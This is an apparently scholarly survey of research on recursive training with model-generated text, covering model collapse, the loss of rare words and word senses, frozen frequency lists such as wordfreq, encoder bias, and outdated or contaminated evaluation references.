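Researchers studying training on model-generated text have mostly asked whether it makes models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described a process they called model collapse, in which models first lose rare events and later produce text with little variety. In their main language experiment, they trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and had it continue each passage. They then trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real text, but the decline was minor when each round of training also included a random 10% of the original text.

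Chance alone can remove rare uses. Suppose a sense makes up 5% of a word's uses and the next training set contains the word 20 times. The probability that the sense is missing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) calls this drift and distinguishes it from selection, in which models or publishers favor some forms over others. Drift doesn't change a form's expected frequency, but in a simple model that only repeats what it has seen, a form that disappears never returns. The factor k in the recurrence represents selection, which shifts the expected frequency in the same direction every time.

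Riis demonstrated drift with a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After 12 rounds of replacing all the text, 47% of the distinct words in Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction remained, but only 21% of the three-word sequences did. A rare sense may depend on a few phrases, so it could disappear while the word remains in use.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new text usually adds to old text instead of replacing it. They trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. Prediction errors grew when each model's output replaced the earlier stories, but stayed the same or fell when the output was added to them. Larger amounts of purely model-generated text did not stop errors from growing, so the benefit came from keeping the original stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these "real" stories, which is fine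 for a test of repeated copying but means that the models never learned from human usage.

The mathematical argument uses a simpler linear model. In round i, the newest batch is 1/i of the accumulated data, and the error it adds is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds there are.

Training on model text can make a model worse even when its error stays bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulating too much model text gives a worse final model than training on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These findings are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Researchers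 have often called both outcomes "model collapse", and *Position* (2025), a critique of this literature, counts eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, November 2026) measured how much fresh human text keeps rare words in circulation. One experiment used Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and the same simple kind of model as Riis's. After 12 rounds, the training text kept 20% of its rare words with no fresh text, 49% with 10% fresh text, 75% with 30% and 86% with 50%. Keeping all past text preserved every rare word. A calculation based only on word frequencies and chance predicted these results to within 0.03, so drift was enough to explain the loss.

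Filtering can make the loss of rare words worse. When Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output that the model itself rated most likely, only 5% of rare words survived ten rounds, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. But filters that select text for how well it works in a task may help. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two larger models on their own output for ten rounds and measured whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar grammatical structures. This score rose to 0.47 by the third round and then fell to 0.31. Keeping the 70% of passages that worked best for tasks such as answering questions and summarizing prevented the fall, while keeping a random 70% did not.

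The supply of human text may depend on the models. In a theoretical part of the paper, Le assumes that people can either find a fact themselves, at a cost c, or ask a model for free. As more people ask the model, fewer supply fresh information, and the model becomes less accurate. If a correct answer is worth 1, people keep switching to the model until its accuracy falls to 1 − c, which is 70% at a cost of 0.3. Low-cost ways to check answers would improve the outcome, but Le did not test this part with real users.

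None of these retraining experiments measured word senses. They measured prediction error, rare words, sentence structure and facts, and *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), an earlier study, measured the variety of vocabulary and syntax. The nearest evidence on senses comes from *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025), which involved no retraining but asked five models to define words with several meanings. Definitions that left out some senses covered common senses more often than rare ones. If models also tend to leave out rare senses in ordinary writing, k would be below 1 for those senses. Researchers could test this with fairly little work by labeling the senses of a few hundred uses of selected words in each round of an experiment like Le's.

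### Recursive semantic normalization

Liapis and Panagopoulos describe a broader loop, which they call recursive semantic normalization, that does not require retraining. In their theory, people and institutions repeatedly select and reuse wording that models generate, and this reuse helps to stabilize or change patterns of meaning. The social part of the loop runs through the text people encounter and the expectations they form. Another part runs through training data and can strengthen the social part.

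They define machine-attributable change as the difference between the language observed in a setting, such as the abstracts of one scientific field, and the language that setting would have had if nobody had adopted any machine-generated material. The size of the change depends on how much of this material people adopt and keep, and on how much the material differs from what would have circulated anyway. In the simplest case, the change is given by the composition formula w(m − h), where m is the share of the model's uses of the word that carry the favored sense. When m equals h, nothing changes, and the model's role could be detected only from records of who wrote what.

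This definition excludes changes that would have happened without models, but it includes both text that models edited and new usage that people adopted from them. Finding machine-attributable change would therefore not by itself show that people mean something different by a word.

Liapis and Panagopoulos also propose that small but sustained uptake can gradually move a community's language toward the usage that models favor. In the recurrence, the change stops partway unless people adopt the usage or institutions preserve it.

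Institutions could make model-generated wording a norm without anyone preferring it. In one of the theory's examples, teachers adopt model-generated phrases for feedback, and the phrases later enter the criteria for marking students' work. Students then lose marks for writing differently. Liapis and Panagopoulos treat correction, shared expectations and inclusion in official documents as signs that a common pattern has become a norm.

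Liapis and Panagopoulos also specify results that would count against the theory. One is that fields with little model use change as much as fields with heavy use. Another is that only word frequencies change even where models are heavily used, which would make the process real but shallow.

### Frequency lists and old baselines

Some widely used records of language now end before ChatGPT's release. The wordfreq dataset, for example, gives word frequencies in many languages, based on online sources up to 2021. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Robyn Speer gave three reasons for freezing it. First, the web, one of its main sources, now contains so much model text that the frequencies would be skewed. Second, X and Reddit had stopped offering their data freely. Third, Speer no longer wanted to do work that could benefit generative AI or that people might confuse with it.

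Only the first reason concerns model text, so cleaner web pages alone would not have saved the dataset. Speer wrote in the notice, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." That is too strong for spoken English, since researchers have transcribed hundreds of thousands of unscripted podcast episodes. But a general frequency list needs writing in dozens of languages, and no comparable source covers that.

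Model-written text could greatly distort an updated frequency list. If models wrote a quarter of the corpus and used a word ten times as often as people do, the word would appear 3.25 times as common as it is in human writing. A teacher using the list might then choose the word for beginners, and a psychologist might overestimate how familiar it is to participants. A dictionary that orders senses by frequency could also put them in the wrong order if models used one sense more often than people do.

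Corpora from before 2022 avoid nearly all of this, but they become a less representative baseline every year. Suppose people's use of a sense has been growing by half a percentage point a year for reasons unrelated to models. Comparing 2026 with 2021 would wrongly attribute 2.5 points of growth to models, and by 2031 the error would reach 5 points. That is more than the growth of the "make use of" cluster for *utilize* in Miletić and Falk's papers, which was four points.

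A baseline corpus can become outdated because it lacks a new sense of a word, as a 2021 corpus mostly lacks the chatbot sense of *prompt*, or because it no longer reflects which sense is most common. Missing words are a poor measure of either problem. One of Le's tests moved a window of 3,000 consecutive sentences through Darwin's book and *Moby-Dick*. When the window moved by its full length, 56% of its rarer words had not occurred in the previous window. This happened because each window was small and covered different material, not because English had changed. Researchers therefore need large baselines with matched topics before they treat a missing word as a sign that the baseline is outdated.

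The best remedy is to keep the old corpus unchanged and collect a small sample of unaided language every year, such as supervised exam answers or unscripted speech. If a word sense has become more common in those samples too, the old corpus no longer represents current human usage. Researchers could use the samples to measure the error in the baseline, but not to tell whether models caused the change.

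### Encoders that share the drift

Encoders, the models that turn each use of a word into a vector, can have the same bias as language models that rate senses. An encoder trained on recent text may give similar vectors to the fuller and looser senses of *utilize* and so understate the shift between them.

The effect can be calculated for a word with two senses. Let D be the cosine distance between their vectors, and let p₁ and p₂ be one sense's share of uses in the two periods. After subtracting the average distance within each period, the average pairwise distance is:

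measured change = D(p₁ − p₂)²

In the worked case, a sense grows from 20% to 46% of uses. If the vectors for the two senses are 60 degrees apart, D is 0.5 and the measured change is about 0.034. If a newer encoder puts them only 30 degrees apart, D is about 0.13 and the measured change for the same texts is 0.009, about a quarter as large.

Researchers can check a result by repeating the measurement with an encoder trained only on text from before 2022, such as the original BERT. If the old encoder detects a shift that a newer one misses, the newer one may have learned the changed usage from its training data. If only the newer encoder detects the shift, the old one may not represent a new sense well, or the newer one may be reacting to the style of model text. People need to read a sample of the uses to decide between these explanations.

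The two encoders should also be equally good at separating word senses in older text. Liapis and Panagopoulos propose measuring change with embeddings but don't propose a test for this. Plisiecki suggests a test that would work, which compares the similarity scores an encoder gives to texts that differ in form but share a meaning with the scores it gives to texts that look alike but differ in meaning. Researchers could run this test with both encoders on the same human-labeled sentences from before 2022. It would be even better to train the same encoder design twice, once on old text and once on an equal amount of new text, so that only the date of the text differed.

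### Reference texts and old test items

Many evaluations compare a model's output with text by people. If models have edited some of these reference texts, the comparison makes the model's output seem closer to human writing than it is. Suppose people use a word in a particular sense 20% of the time and a model does so 60% of the time. If 30% of the word's uses in the "human" references come from the model, the sense will appear in 32% of the word's uses there. The apparent gap between people and the model shrinks from 40 percentage points to 28. A developer who rewards similarity to these references also rewards the model's own usage.

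To check whether a model was used to write the reference texts it is evaluated against, researchers can score the same outputs against two sets of references on matched topics, one from before ChatGPT's release and one from after it. If the outputs are much closer to the newer set, the model may have been used to write some of it. Human usage may also have changed, so a third set is useful, made up of recent texts with reliable evidence that people wrote them unaided. AI-text detectors make too many errors to provide that evidence.

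Old references and test items have the opposite weakness, since they can count real new usage as an error. A 2020 test of word senses might offer "cue for an actor" and "on time" as meanings of *prompt*. Neither fits "The prompt was too long for the chatbot", and a system that gave the correct meaning would be marked wrong. If 5 of 100 reference answers were outdated, a perfect system would score 95%.

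An old test can also reward outdated knowledge. Le trained models on facts about 2,000 fictional people, some of whom moved to another city between rounds. With 30% fresh text and a 40% chance of moving each round, models that kept their parameters between rounds named a former city for 21% of the people. An answer key from an earlier round would have marked some of these answers as correct.

Researchers can check the official answers by having current readers answer a random sample of the items without seeing those answers, with "none of these" as an option. If most readers reject an official answer for a sentence written today, the test needs another accepted answer, even if the new usage came from models. The old answer should still apply to older sentences, so each item needs to include the date of its sentence. Researchers can then report scores for old and recent usage separately.
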